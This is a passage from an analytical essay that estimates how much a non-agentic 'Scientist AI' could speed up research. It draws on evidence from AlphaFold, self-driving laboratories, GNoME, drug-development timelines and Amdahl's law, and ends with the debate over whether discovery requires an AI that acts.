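The most widely quoted figures come from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an evaluation by the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. It compared researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. Other recent advances in the field, some of which don't involve AI, came with similar gains in papers.

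The 45% increase is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures stayed flat. If a third of the field had adopted AlphaFold and solved 45% more structures because of it, the total would have risen by about 15%. Part of the gap may be because Hill and Stein removed batches of near-identical structures from their count. The more likely explanation is that productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner, and Hill and Stein cite earlier research that found this pattern among structural biologists. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but they concede that they can't establish strict causal links.

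Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked for effects on medicine. A paper linked to AlphaFold was about twice as likely as an ordinary structural biology paper to be cited by a clinical article, a figure Google DeepMind (2025) has quoted. But the difference disappeared when they compared researchers or laboratories instead of papers. A clinical citation also doesn't show that the research led to a treatment. Google DeepMind helped to pay for the evaluation, although the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods. The Innovation Growth Lab described AlphaFold's contribution to applied work as "moderate and mixed".

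### How many experiments an optimiser saves

Researchers can measure speed more directly for tools that recommend experiments. The most common of these is Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good recipe in few attempts. It fits a model to the results so far, predicts how each untried recipe would turn out, and recommends one that looks promising or whose outcome is very uncertain. Unlike the designs described earlier, which look for the most informative result, it looks for the best one. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the recommended experiments.

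The usual measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the new method needs

An optimiser's acceleration factor is the number of attempts random search typically needs to reach a result, divided by the number the optimiser typically needs to reach the same result. Suppose a coffee roaster wants a roast in the best 1% of all combinations of beans, temperature and time. If she picks combinations at random, each attempt misses with probability 0.99, so n attempts all miss with probability 0.99^n. This falls to one half when n is 69. If an optimiser typically needs 23 roasts, its acceleration factor is 69/23, or 3.

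Now suppose she wants a roast in the best 0.1%. Choosing at random, she needs 693 roasts for an even chance of finding one. If the optimiser needs 42, the speedup factor is 16.5. Only the target has changed, so a published factor means little unless the target is also given.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected 33 acceleration factors from research on materials and chemistry. The median was 6 and the range ran from 1.3 to 100. Sorting their cases by reference method gives a more useful picture:

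| Reference method | Cases | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Evenly spread experiments | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| A human | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 in both |

In most laboratories the alternative to an optimiser is a person, but only two cases include a human comparison, and both are weak evidence. The first was a simulation with a single temperature to adjust. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best setting, and the optimiser needed 10. The second compared a human with random choice, not with an optimiser. If the entry follows the same order as the others, random choice won.

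The review includes a better comparison with humans, though without an acceleration factor. Fifty expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to improve the yield of the same reaction, using a large set of results from earlier experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

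The chemists' early lead presumably came from their knowledge of chemistry. Prior knowledge can also help an optimiser. In another case in the review, the task was to find the toughest of a family of small mechanical structures. An optimiser that started with computer simulations of the structures needed a tenth as many experiments as the same optimiser without them. This may be the most encouraging result in the review for a Scientist AI, because it is supposed to bring a whole field's knowledge to every choice.

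The published factors are probably higher than a laboratory should expect, for several reasons. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 articles on self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% had tried to measure performance, and researchers have less reason to publish a comparison if their optimiser did poorly. In 19 of the 33 cases, the optimiser chose from a table of finished experiments. Only seven cases used new physical experiments for both the optimiser and the reference method. Those seven have a higher median factor, 18, but in four of them the reference was a set of evenly spread experiments, which seems to be easy to beat.

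The factors also often leave out setup work. If the roaster had to spend 50 roasts learning which temperatures burn the beans before she could use either method, the ratio in the easier example would fall from 3 (69/23) to about 1.6 (119/73). The factors also count experiments, not days, so a factor of 6 doesn't mean that a project finishes six times sooner.

An optimiser can reach a good result sooner without reaching a better one. Adesiji and colleagues also report an enhancement factor, which is the best result the optimiser has found divided by the best the reference method has found after the same number of experiments. In studies that measured the property itself, this factor was between 1 and 2, and for the mechanical structures it peaked at about 1.2. The advantage was greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, after which random choice slowly caught up.

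### GNoME's crystals

A tool can produce far more results and still give scientists little they can use. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, published in November 2023 by Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called GNoME that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 appeared to be stable. Earlier calculations had identified about 48,000 stable crystals, so the catalogue grew almost ninefold. At the time, laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*.

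The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) then reviewed some of the entries. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, reports "scant evidence" of crystals that were new, useful and possible to make. They picked ten stable entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. More than 41,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements that are mostly too scarce or dangerous to use. One is actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

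The most common fault came from the physics in the calculations, which treat crystals as if they were at absolute zero. There, two very similar metals can settle into a regular pattern, each in its own places. At the temperatures of a real furnace, the metals would mix at random and form a familiar crystal containing both. The database can therefore list many arrangements of what a chemist would call one material. This is another case of misspecification, and making more predictions with the same calculations adds more entries with the same fault.

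Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students could see something wrong with one of the predicted compounds, H2O11. Two other critics, Cheetham and Seshadri, still thought the method promising and wanted more experts in crystals and synthesis involved.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make some of the predicted materials, and its results were similarly disputed. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that by "new" they meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They confirmed 36 of the 40 successes they had reported and called the other four inconclusive. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search that found close matches in an existing database for all 43 of the A-Lab crystals it examined, including two with the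 same composition. The search took a few seconds, so a similar check before the experiments would have taken almost no time.

### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), is the largest study of AI in science. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained for the study identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the AI in them was older machine learning that classifies or predicts, so the study is relevant to non-agentic tools.

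Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These figures measure volume and attention, and they mainly compare different people. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish the cause. Prolific scientists also have more chances to write a paper that uses AI, which could produce a gap even if AI saved nobody any time. The AlphaFold evaluation, which had stricter controls, found a 2.5% gain in papers. It covered only one tool, but its much smaller estimate is a reason to doubt that adopting AI triples anyone's output.

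Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. For each batch of papers, they measured the distance from the centre to the farthest point. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that they built on it separately.

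AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, since it drew biologists towards proteins they had neglected. The availability of data may explain the difference. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates on topics where data are already abundant, and that a topic's funding and original impact were almost unrelated to this. AlphaFold supplied structures for proteins that had no known structure. Whether a Scientist AI widened or narrowed research might therefore depend on how well it could answer questions in areas with little data.

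### A study to leave out

Readers of this literature are likely to come across *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper with much more exciting results. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted it in November 2024. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper's main claims were that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations.

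In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* announced that the university had "no confidence" in the paper's data or findings and had asked for it to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, added that nobody should rely on it in discussions of AI and science. By then, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service had both referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Its numbers can still turn up in forecasts through documents that cite it.

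The paper was attractive because it seemed to follow one tool from new materials to finished products. The sound studies above only measure a stage of research or count papers and citations. An estimate of AI's effect on science that relies on the 44% figure has no valid data behind it.

### From fixed questions to open ones

AlphaFold had a precisely defined task, a competition to score it and an archive of experimental structures to learn from. The optimisers adjusted at most ten settings, and somebody had already chosen those settings, their ranges and the quantity to improve. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when a bottleneck is clearly defined and data already exist. A Scientist AI is meant to be general, so people would also ask it questions that meet neither condition. An acceleration factor of 6 for mixing battery fluids is very weak evidence of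 how well it would explain a disease.

Generality could also be an advantage. AlphaFold's predictions do not seem to have prompted more drug testing, perhaps because a protein's shape is too little evidence of whether it matters in a disease. A system that could combine shapes with genetics, patient records and experiments on cells might pick out the few hundred proteins with newly predicted shapes that are most worth studying. Biologists would still have to confirm the link to a disease, which is slow, but they would waste less time on the wrong proteins. No tool covered here has been tried at this, so the possible gain is a guess.

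The measured effects carry over best to a Scientist AI that knows only one field, a narrow version that Bengio and colleagues think might be enough for now. In a field with a large archive of reliable results and an agreed way to score predictions, such a system could plausibly do for its users what AlphaFold did for structural biologists. But many fields have no such archive, and building one can take a long time. The archive of protein structures had been growing for almost fifty years when AlphaFold 2 was trained on it.

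## How large could the overall speedup be?

Bengio's group gives no figure for the speedup, so an estimate has to start from how researchers spend their time now. It also has to assume that someone builds the system and it works roughly as hoped. Anyone who doubts the Predictor's accuracy has reason to discount all the numbers.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. The same is true of research. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

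speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 100-week project, thinking (including reading and analysis) might take 20 weeks, experiments 60, and trials, approval and writing-up the other 20. These shares are made up, and real projects vary a great deal.

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | The rest | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.25 |
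| Thinking 10 times faster, a third of the experiments | 2 | 20 | 20 | 42 | 2.4 |
| Thinking 10 times faster, a sixth of the experiments | 2 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster, no experiments | 2 | 0 | 20 | 22 | 4.5 |

Most of the possible speedup comes from needing fewer experiments. Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further adds little. In the row with a third of the experiments, making thinking 1,000 times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speedup only from 2.4 to 2.5.

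If a Scientist AI needed only a sixth of the experiments, it would match the median acceleration factor of existing optimisers. That median comes mostly from comparisons with random choice, though, and the one simulation with experts gave a factor of only about 1.3. With that saving, and with thinking ten times faster, the project would take 68 weeks, a speedup of about 1.5. The speedup in the last row would require a Predictor so reliable that nobody checks it, which is hard to imagine in a field where anything is still unknown.

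The table also assumes that the laboratory runs its experiments one after another. Suppose instead that it runs 60 experiments in six batches of ten, and each batch takes ten weeks, for a total of 60 weeks. An optimiser that needs only 20 experiments, but needs each result before choosing the next, would take 200 weeks. If it could choose them in two batches of ten, it would take 20 weeks. A system that saves experiments therefore saves time only if it can also plan good batches.

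### How long a medicine takes

For medicines, published figures can replace the made-up shares. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), written for the US health department, estimates the average time each stage takes. Companies often begin one phase of human trials before finishing the previous one, so the table counts the months from the start of each stage to the start of the next. The Phase 2 and 3 figures come from applying the paper's method to its averages.

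| Stage | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal research | 31.2 | 27% |
| Phase 1 (safety, about 50 people per trial) | 16.6 | 14% |
| Phase 2 (first signs of benefit, about 235 people) | 27.2 | 23% |
| Phase 3 (confirmation, about 630 people) | 25.9 | 22% |
| Review by the US regulator | 16.2 | 14% |

If a Scientist AI made all the laboratory and animal research instantaneous, the total would fall from 117 months to 86, a speedup of 1.36. Cutting that research to a third of its length would give a speedup of 1.22.

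Other sources give longer times for the human stages, which leaves even less to gain from faster laboratory research. The health data company IQVIA (2026) gives a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. A chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to authorisation. If the human stages last ten years, instantaneous laboratory research would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.26.

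A Scientist AI might also shorten the trial stage. IQVIA attributes the long timelines to slow enrolment, the length of the trials and the gaps between them. Better planning might close some of the gaps, and better predictions might justify smaller trials. If these savings cut the three phases by a quarter and the laboratory stage fell to a third of its current length, the overall speedup would be about 1.5 times. Doubling the speed would require instantaneous laboratory research and trial phases 39% shorter than now. Some trial time cannot be removed, because a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years has to last at least three years.

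AJMC (2026) describes a study of how long drugs took to get from the first human trial to a decision on insurance coverage in the United States, France, Germany and Switzerland. Over the decade studied, the times in the four countries stayed about the same or grew. The American median was 9.3 years. Most of those drugs entered trials before today's AI existed, though, so the study can't show how AI will affect these times.

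These figures also leave out the years that other scientists have often spent finding out what causes a disease before a company begins work on a drug. Adding five years of such research to the table, and cutting the time for all laboratory work to a third, raises the speedup from 1.22 to about 1.5. For a disease that nobody understands, the early research could take decades, and a Scientist AI might save much more time.

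### Where tests are cheap

The potential speedup is much larger in fields where a computer can run the test. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, timed each step in a search for catalysts. The test was a quantum-mechanical calculation of how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal surface. Testing each catalyst takes about 200 of these calculations, one for each way the molecule could attach.

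With traditional methods a calculation took 72 hours, including the time a finished or failed job waited for someone to notice it. Automation and better starting guesses cut this to 20 hours. An algorithm that chose which catalyst to examine next found all the good ones in a set of about 300 with a third of the calculations that random search needed. Multiplying 72/20 by 3 gives 10.8, and Kavalsky and colleagues report a speedup of about 10. The speedup rose to between 15 and 20 when they trained a model to predict most of the results and calculated only 10% to 25% of them.

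Only part of this gain would come from a Scientist AI. Choosing the candidates contributed a factor of 3, and replacing calculations with predictions contributed a factor of up to 2. Most of the rest came from ordinary automation and from rules of thumb about where to place the molecule. Kavalsky and colleagues caution that random search doesn't represent how chemists search, since they start with knowledge of the field. They took the timings of the manual tasks from a single researcher.

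The search also yields only a calculated number, and somebody still has to make the catalyst and test it. If the search takes a tenth of the project's time, making it ten times faster makes the project only about 1.1 times faster.

Mathematics may be the best case, because a proof can be the final product and a computer can check it with almost no effort. But people still have to understand a result to build on it. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can review them. If reading and understanding took 5% of the time the research originally took, and could not be sped up, the overall speedup could not exceed 20 times.

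### More successes from the same number of attempts

A Scientist AI could also raise output by helping laboratories choose better projects, even if each project takes as long as before. According to Sertkaya and Berger, about 8.5% of drug candidates that enter laboratory and animal research reach the market. At that rate, a company that starts 100 candidates a year gets about 8.5 drugs a year, whether each takes ten years or five. Doubling the success rate would raise that to about 17.

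The Predictor wouldn't have to be perfect to come close to this. If it screened out half of the candidates that would fail, and none that would succeed, the success rate among the rest would be 15.7%. If it also screened out a fifth of those that would succeed, the rate would be 12.9%, still about 1.5 times today's. The company would need more ideas to replace the rejected candidates, but AI systems already produce plenty.

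The history of the drug industry shows how much such choices matter. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell named this Eroom's law in 2012, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the improvement of computer chips. Yet research tools had improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

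Scannell and Bosley use what they call predictive validity to explain the contrast. Predictive validity is the correlation between a candidate's score in a test, such as its effect on sick mice, and its value in patients. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it ranks the candidates perfectly.

Their model can compare improving a test with screening more candidates. Suppose one candidate in 100 would help patients, and a company pursues only the best-scoring one in every 1,000. If the test has a correlation of 0.5, about 23% of the candidates the company pursues will work. Screening ten times as many candidates and pursuing one in 10,000 raises this to about 35%, and so does improving the correlation to 0.6 without any extra screening.

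Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 in the correlation helped more than a tenfold increase in the number of candidates tested, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold change. They also calculated how many candidates a laboratory must screen for each good one it finds, if a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 candidates, two tests at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70.

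They suspect that the industry has few good tests left to use, because a disease with a good animal model soon gets a good treatment, and research then moves to diseases with poor models. This is a hypothesis, and a slow fall in the models' average validity would be hard to measure. But such a fall would explain how the tools could improve so much while the results got worse.

### Could a Scientist AI predict what happens in people?

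Combining tests can raise predictive validity. Two tests that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in patients reach 0.63 together if their errors are independent, but only 0.53 if they mostly make the same mistakes and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Scannell and Bosley warn that adding a second test can even make decisions worse when it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the outcome. A Predictor that learned which tests share their mistakes could weight them properly. By the arithmetic above, a gain from 0.5 to 0.63 is worth more than a tenfold increase in screening.

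The available data limit the speedup, however much computing the Predictor gets. If everything known about a drug comes from mice that don't respond like people, even a superb Predictor will mostly be good at predicting how mice respond. It should at least give an uncertain answer about people, which would be useful. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that researchers rarely admit that their disease models are poor, because they fear that their programmes will be cut, whereas an honest Predictor's answers wouldn't depend on whose programme was at risk.

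In the same interview, Scannell said that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010, and that about 90% of projects still fail in people. He thinks well of companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to do more with it. But he said feeding AI data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can ...". He also sees little reason for companies to pay for better biological models, since competitors can copy the drug target as soon as the first trial results come out.

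Co-Scientist's test on liver scarring included a small comparison with a human expert. According to Google DeepMind, Co-Scientist picked three drugs, and Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two others using his own expertise. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. This difference could be chance, since if two of the five drugs were chosen at random, both would be Co-Scientist's picks 30% of the time. It is also unclear how well tests in cultured cells predict whether a drug will work in patients.

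### Spending the savings on the slow parts

Amdahl's law assumes the rest of the work stays as slow as before. But if thinking becomes cheap, a laboratory can spend the money it saves on more experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) includes this shift in spending in an economic model of how much progress a research budget buys.

About a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If everything in the first group became infinitely productive, the other two-thirds would still limit progress, and the speedup would be 1.5 by Amdahl's law. A laboratory could also spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining work, which would multiply progress by another 1.5, for a total speedup of 2.25.

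Jones considers this too generous, because AI can't replace telescopes or buildings. If AI could do only half of the non-labour work, a sixth of the budget would become free, and the gain would be 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. Jones also considers a case where all the non-labour work becomes infinitely productive and machines take over a quarter of what researchers do. Half of the budget is then free, so the gain is at most 2 × 2, or 4.

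By the same rule, free and instant thinking in the 100-week project would raise progress per pound by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.6, if thinking also took 20% of the money. But this holds only where money can buy more of what is scarce. A second incubator doubles the number of cell cultures a laboratory can grow, but the cells grow no faster, so the extra money would produce more results per year without bringing the next one much sooner.

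The squares in these calculations depend on how badly one slow task holds back the rest. Jones takes this from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field behaved about as Amdahl's law assumes. That study compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that computers do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

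Jones thinks speedups of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than a tenfold one, and argues they would still matter enormously. If productivity grew at 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times. But the first years would probably bring the largest gain, because in many areas each advance makes the next one harder to find.

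### Other estimates and a government target

The overall speedup depends partly on how much of a scientist's work a system that only thinks could take over. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* examined a standard US list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing papers and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

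If every task took the same amount of time, doing the six instantly would speed up the work by a factor of 1.75. If the top five tasks took all the time, the factor would be 1.25. Nobody knows how the time is really divided, and the labels are debatable. For example, Epoch AI put "plan and direct studies" outside pure reasoning, though a Scientist AI is meant to help with the planning. In a later article about AI researchers' jobs, Epoch AI complained that this list describes work too coarsely. The analysis still suits a Scientist AI better than today's agents, which can operate software and coordinate long projects as well as reason.

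The US government has a higher target than most of these figures. The Department of Energy (2025) announced in November 2025 that its Genesis Mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, repeated the goal in June 2026.

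Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. In drug research, productivity would have to rise almost as fast as it used to fall under Eroom's law. By Amdahl's law, making some of a project's work instantaneous doubles its speed only if that work took up half of the project's time. In Jones's model, doubling the progress from a fixed budget requires 29% of the spending to become free. Doubling is therefore possible in theory, but the goal applies to supercomputers, national laboratories and AI of every kind, so it is poor evidence of what a system that only answers questions could do.

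Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast a much larger speedup, a "compressed 21st century" in which AI fits 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. But he assumes AI that does the research itself.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Faster thinking can leave testing as the bottleneck. Google DeepMind argues that AI has made ideas easy to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive, and that the gap is growing outside mathematics and computing. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. A laboratory that gets ten times as many hypotheses from AI but can't run more tests benefits only if somebody can pick out the better hypotheses, which again depends on predictive validity.

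Google DeepMind wants governments to fund automated laboratories and more experimental facilities. It concedes that automated laboratories are expensive to build and suit only some fields, and that the speed of cells and chemical reactions still limits how fast experiments can run.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI could even slow science down. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures available, progress has been steady or slowing. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI that helps people write more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

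They suggest several ways more output could mean less progress. When there are too many papers to read, scientists fall back on the ones everybody already cites, and new ideas go unnoticed. Mistakes also spread, and errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before chatbots became common. When a model predicts well, people may also feel less need to replace a wrong theory.

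A little extra work could cancel the gain from faster thinking. In the 100-week project, thinking ten times faster saves 18 weeks. If the researchers had to spend 18 more weeks sorting through other people's AI-assisted results, they would finish no sooner than before.

However, measures of scientific progress are crude. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one that uses citations to identify papers that change a field's direction, and it does not count AlphaFold as one of them. Their argument is also about AI like that available in 2025, used by scientists whose careers depend on publishing. If a Scientist AI separated claims from facts as well as its designers hope, it could help researchers find errors and decide what to read. But nothing in the design would stop researchers from using it to write more papers, and universities would still reward them for doing so.

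### A range for each kind of field

The table gives a rough range for the time from question to result, assuming that the Scientist AI works and that a flood of papers doesn't cancel out the gain.

| Kind of research | Speedup | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and some computing | 5 to 20 | Computers do the checking, and people's reading and understanding take between 5% and 20% of the original time |
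| Searching for materials by computer | 3 to 20 | The low end has better choice of candidates only, and the high end adds automation and predicted results |
| Laboratory science | 1.2 to 3 | The low end has faster thinking only, and at the high end five-sixths of the experiments become unnecessary |
| New medicines, from laboratory to approval | 1.2 to 1.5 | Laboratory research falls to a third, and at the high end trials also become a quarter shorter |

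For laboratory science, a reasonable central guess is a speedup of about 2 times. Thinking ten times faster and running half as many experiments would give 1.9. Halving the number of experiments is a larger saving than the 1.3-fold saving in the simulation with experts, but a Scientist AI would draw on far more knowledge for each choice than that optimiser had. It is also a much smaller saving than optimisers achieve against random choice.

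For medicines, success rates could matter more than speed. If choosing better candidates doubled the share that reach patients, the same number of attempts would produce twice as many drugs, even if each took almost as long as today. This is the most valuable possibility here, but also one of the least certain, because it would require predictions about people that no current test provides.

A single figure for all of science should give most weight to the slow fields, because many inventions need advances in several fields. A better battery might need a new material, which a computer can find ten times faster, and ageing tests, which AI can speed up by a factor of only 1.3. If each step previously took half the time, the battery would arrive 2.3 times sooner. If the computer search were a hundred times faster instead of ten, that would rise only to 2.6.

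## Does discovery require a system that learns by acting?

The estimates of the speedup assume that someone builds a Scientist AI and that it works. Several critics doubt that it would work, because they think a system becomes good at discovery by acting, which means choosing what to examine, trying things and learning from the results. If they are right, a system that only answers questions will always discover less than an agent with the same computing power.

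Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that a competitive AI might have to run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt as it goes. They reply that people or Scaffold code can do all this while the Predictor stays non-agentic. To defeat the proposal, critics have to show that the Predictor itself must act, or must learn by acting, because Bengio and colleagues already accept that somebody has to act.

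### Choosing what to learn from

The best-known version of the case is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Part of the argument is economic, because people usually want a thing done more than they want advice on how to do it. Gwern also argues that an AI that chooses its own data, computation and experiments will learn more than one that takes what it is given, so the best system for answering questions will probably be an agent.

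Gwern offers a short proof. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it is a tool. It can therefore do anything a tool can do, and it does better whenever an action would help. He adds the condition that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof also holds only if the agent answers questions as accurately as a system trained only to answer them. Training may not produce such an agent, just as years of working on commission may leave a car salesman bad at judging his own cars impartially, even when he is free to do so.

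The gains from choosing data are more convincing than the proof. Suppose a seed company wants to find the temperature above which a seed won't sprout, to within a tenth of a degree, and knows only that it is between 0 and 100 °C. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need about 2,000 tests before the remaining range is typically that narrow. If it starts at 50 °C, moves to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it needs ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gains in practice are usually smaller. For experiments that shift effort towards whatever is hardest to estimate, he mentions improvements of 50% or more over an even split.

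But the company gets this gain from choosing its tests well, and it doesn't matter who plants the seeds. If every temperature is equally likely beforehand, testing the midpoint has the highest expected information gain, exactly one bit. A Scientist AI could calculate this and tell a technician which temperature to test, and the technician would still need only ten tests.

Gwern also uses "action" much more broadly than Bengio's group does. His list includes attention, which almost every language model uses to focus on the relevant parts of its input, as well as spending more computation on hard questions, picking the most useful examples from a dataset, and tuning the training process automatically. None of these techniques needs a reward for changing anything outside the computer. Bengio and colleagues would even let a learned component choose which tools to call, provided it is judged by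 the score on the training objective and not by its effect on the world. A Scientist AI could therefore adopt most of the list.

A Scientist AI could not learn from its own actions in an environment. Gwern's example of such learning is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go and reached the level of a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never occurred in the human games. Gwern argues that records of human behaviour generally have such gaps. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so records of their behaviour don't show what happens after one. The scientific literature has a similar gap because journals publish few failed experiments.

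Gwern concludes that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", because it gives its best guess from the data it has, and people who collect more data will mostly give it more of the same. This fairly describes a tool whose users collect data without consulting it. In the research cycle, however, people would collect the data that the system had identified as most informative, so each round should fill some of the gaps in its data.

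AlphaGo's advantage also depended on having a simulator, because a computer with the rules of Go can quickly play millions of games against itself. No such simulator exists for most of chemistry or biology, so an agent would have to wait for laboratory results just as a Scientist AI would. Gwern's argument is stronger for skills that come with practice, such as knowing what to try after a calculation has failed. An agent can practise those on a computer. The Predictor would have to learn them from records of other people's attempts, because training it on its own interactions with the world would take it outside the setting that LawZero's safety argument covers.

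### What static data can teach

In a reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, and he doesn't insist on keeping a person involved in every process. He disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. Barak argues that it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data. He compares GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift is the model trained to predict text, which took about 99.9% of the computing. The adapter is the small amount of further training that turned it into a chatbot people wanted to use.

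On this view, tools and agents are specialised parts that work together, and the tool does the most demanding work. This resembles LawZero's plan, in which a large Predictor does the reasoning and smaller, simpler parts carry out actions.

The 99.9% figure is out of date, though. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, and AI companies have since moved much more of their computing into reinforcement learning, presumably because it works. The share of computing is also a poor measure of what each stage contributes, since a small stage can still be essential. If a model needs a little reinforcement learning to use its knowledge on a long problem, a system without it could know a great deal and still be a poor researcher.

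Static data also depend on somebody having acted. The text GPT-3.5 learned from includes the results of centuries of experiments, and a model trained on the writings of people who had never tried anything would know much less. Barak's reply therefore counters the claim that the Predictor must act, but it is no reason to think science could do without action.

### Mites and weak hives

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can work out what explains a correlation without taking actions or making assumptions about causes. The first thing may cause the second, the second may cause the first, something else may cause both, or the sample may be skewed. On this argument, a system that never acts would be unable to understand the world, however much it read.

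Two variables are enough to show the problem. A beekeeper inspects 100 hives for mites and notes which colonies are weak.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Mites | 40 | 10 |
| No mites | 10 | 40 |

Theory A is that mites weaken colonies. Half the hives catch mites, and 80% of those become weak, compared with 20% of the rest. Theory B is that weak colonies can't keep mites out. Half the hives become weak for some other reason, and 80% of those catch mites, compared with 20% of the rest. Both theories predict the numbers in the table. If the beekeeper considers them equally likely at the start, she should still do so after inspecting a million hives, because whatever she sees in each hive is equally probable under both.

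Now suppose she keeps mites out of 20 new hives. Theory A predicts that 20% of them will become weak, and theory B predicts 50%. If four become weak, the result is 47 times as probable under A as under B. The probability of A then rises from 50% to 98%, a bigger change than she would get from observing a million hives without intervening.

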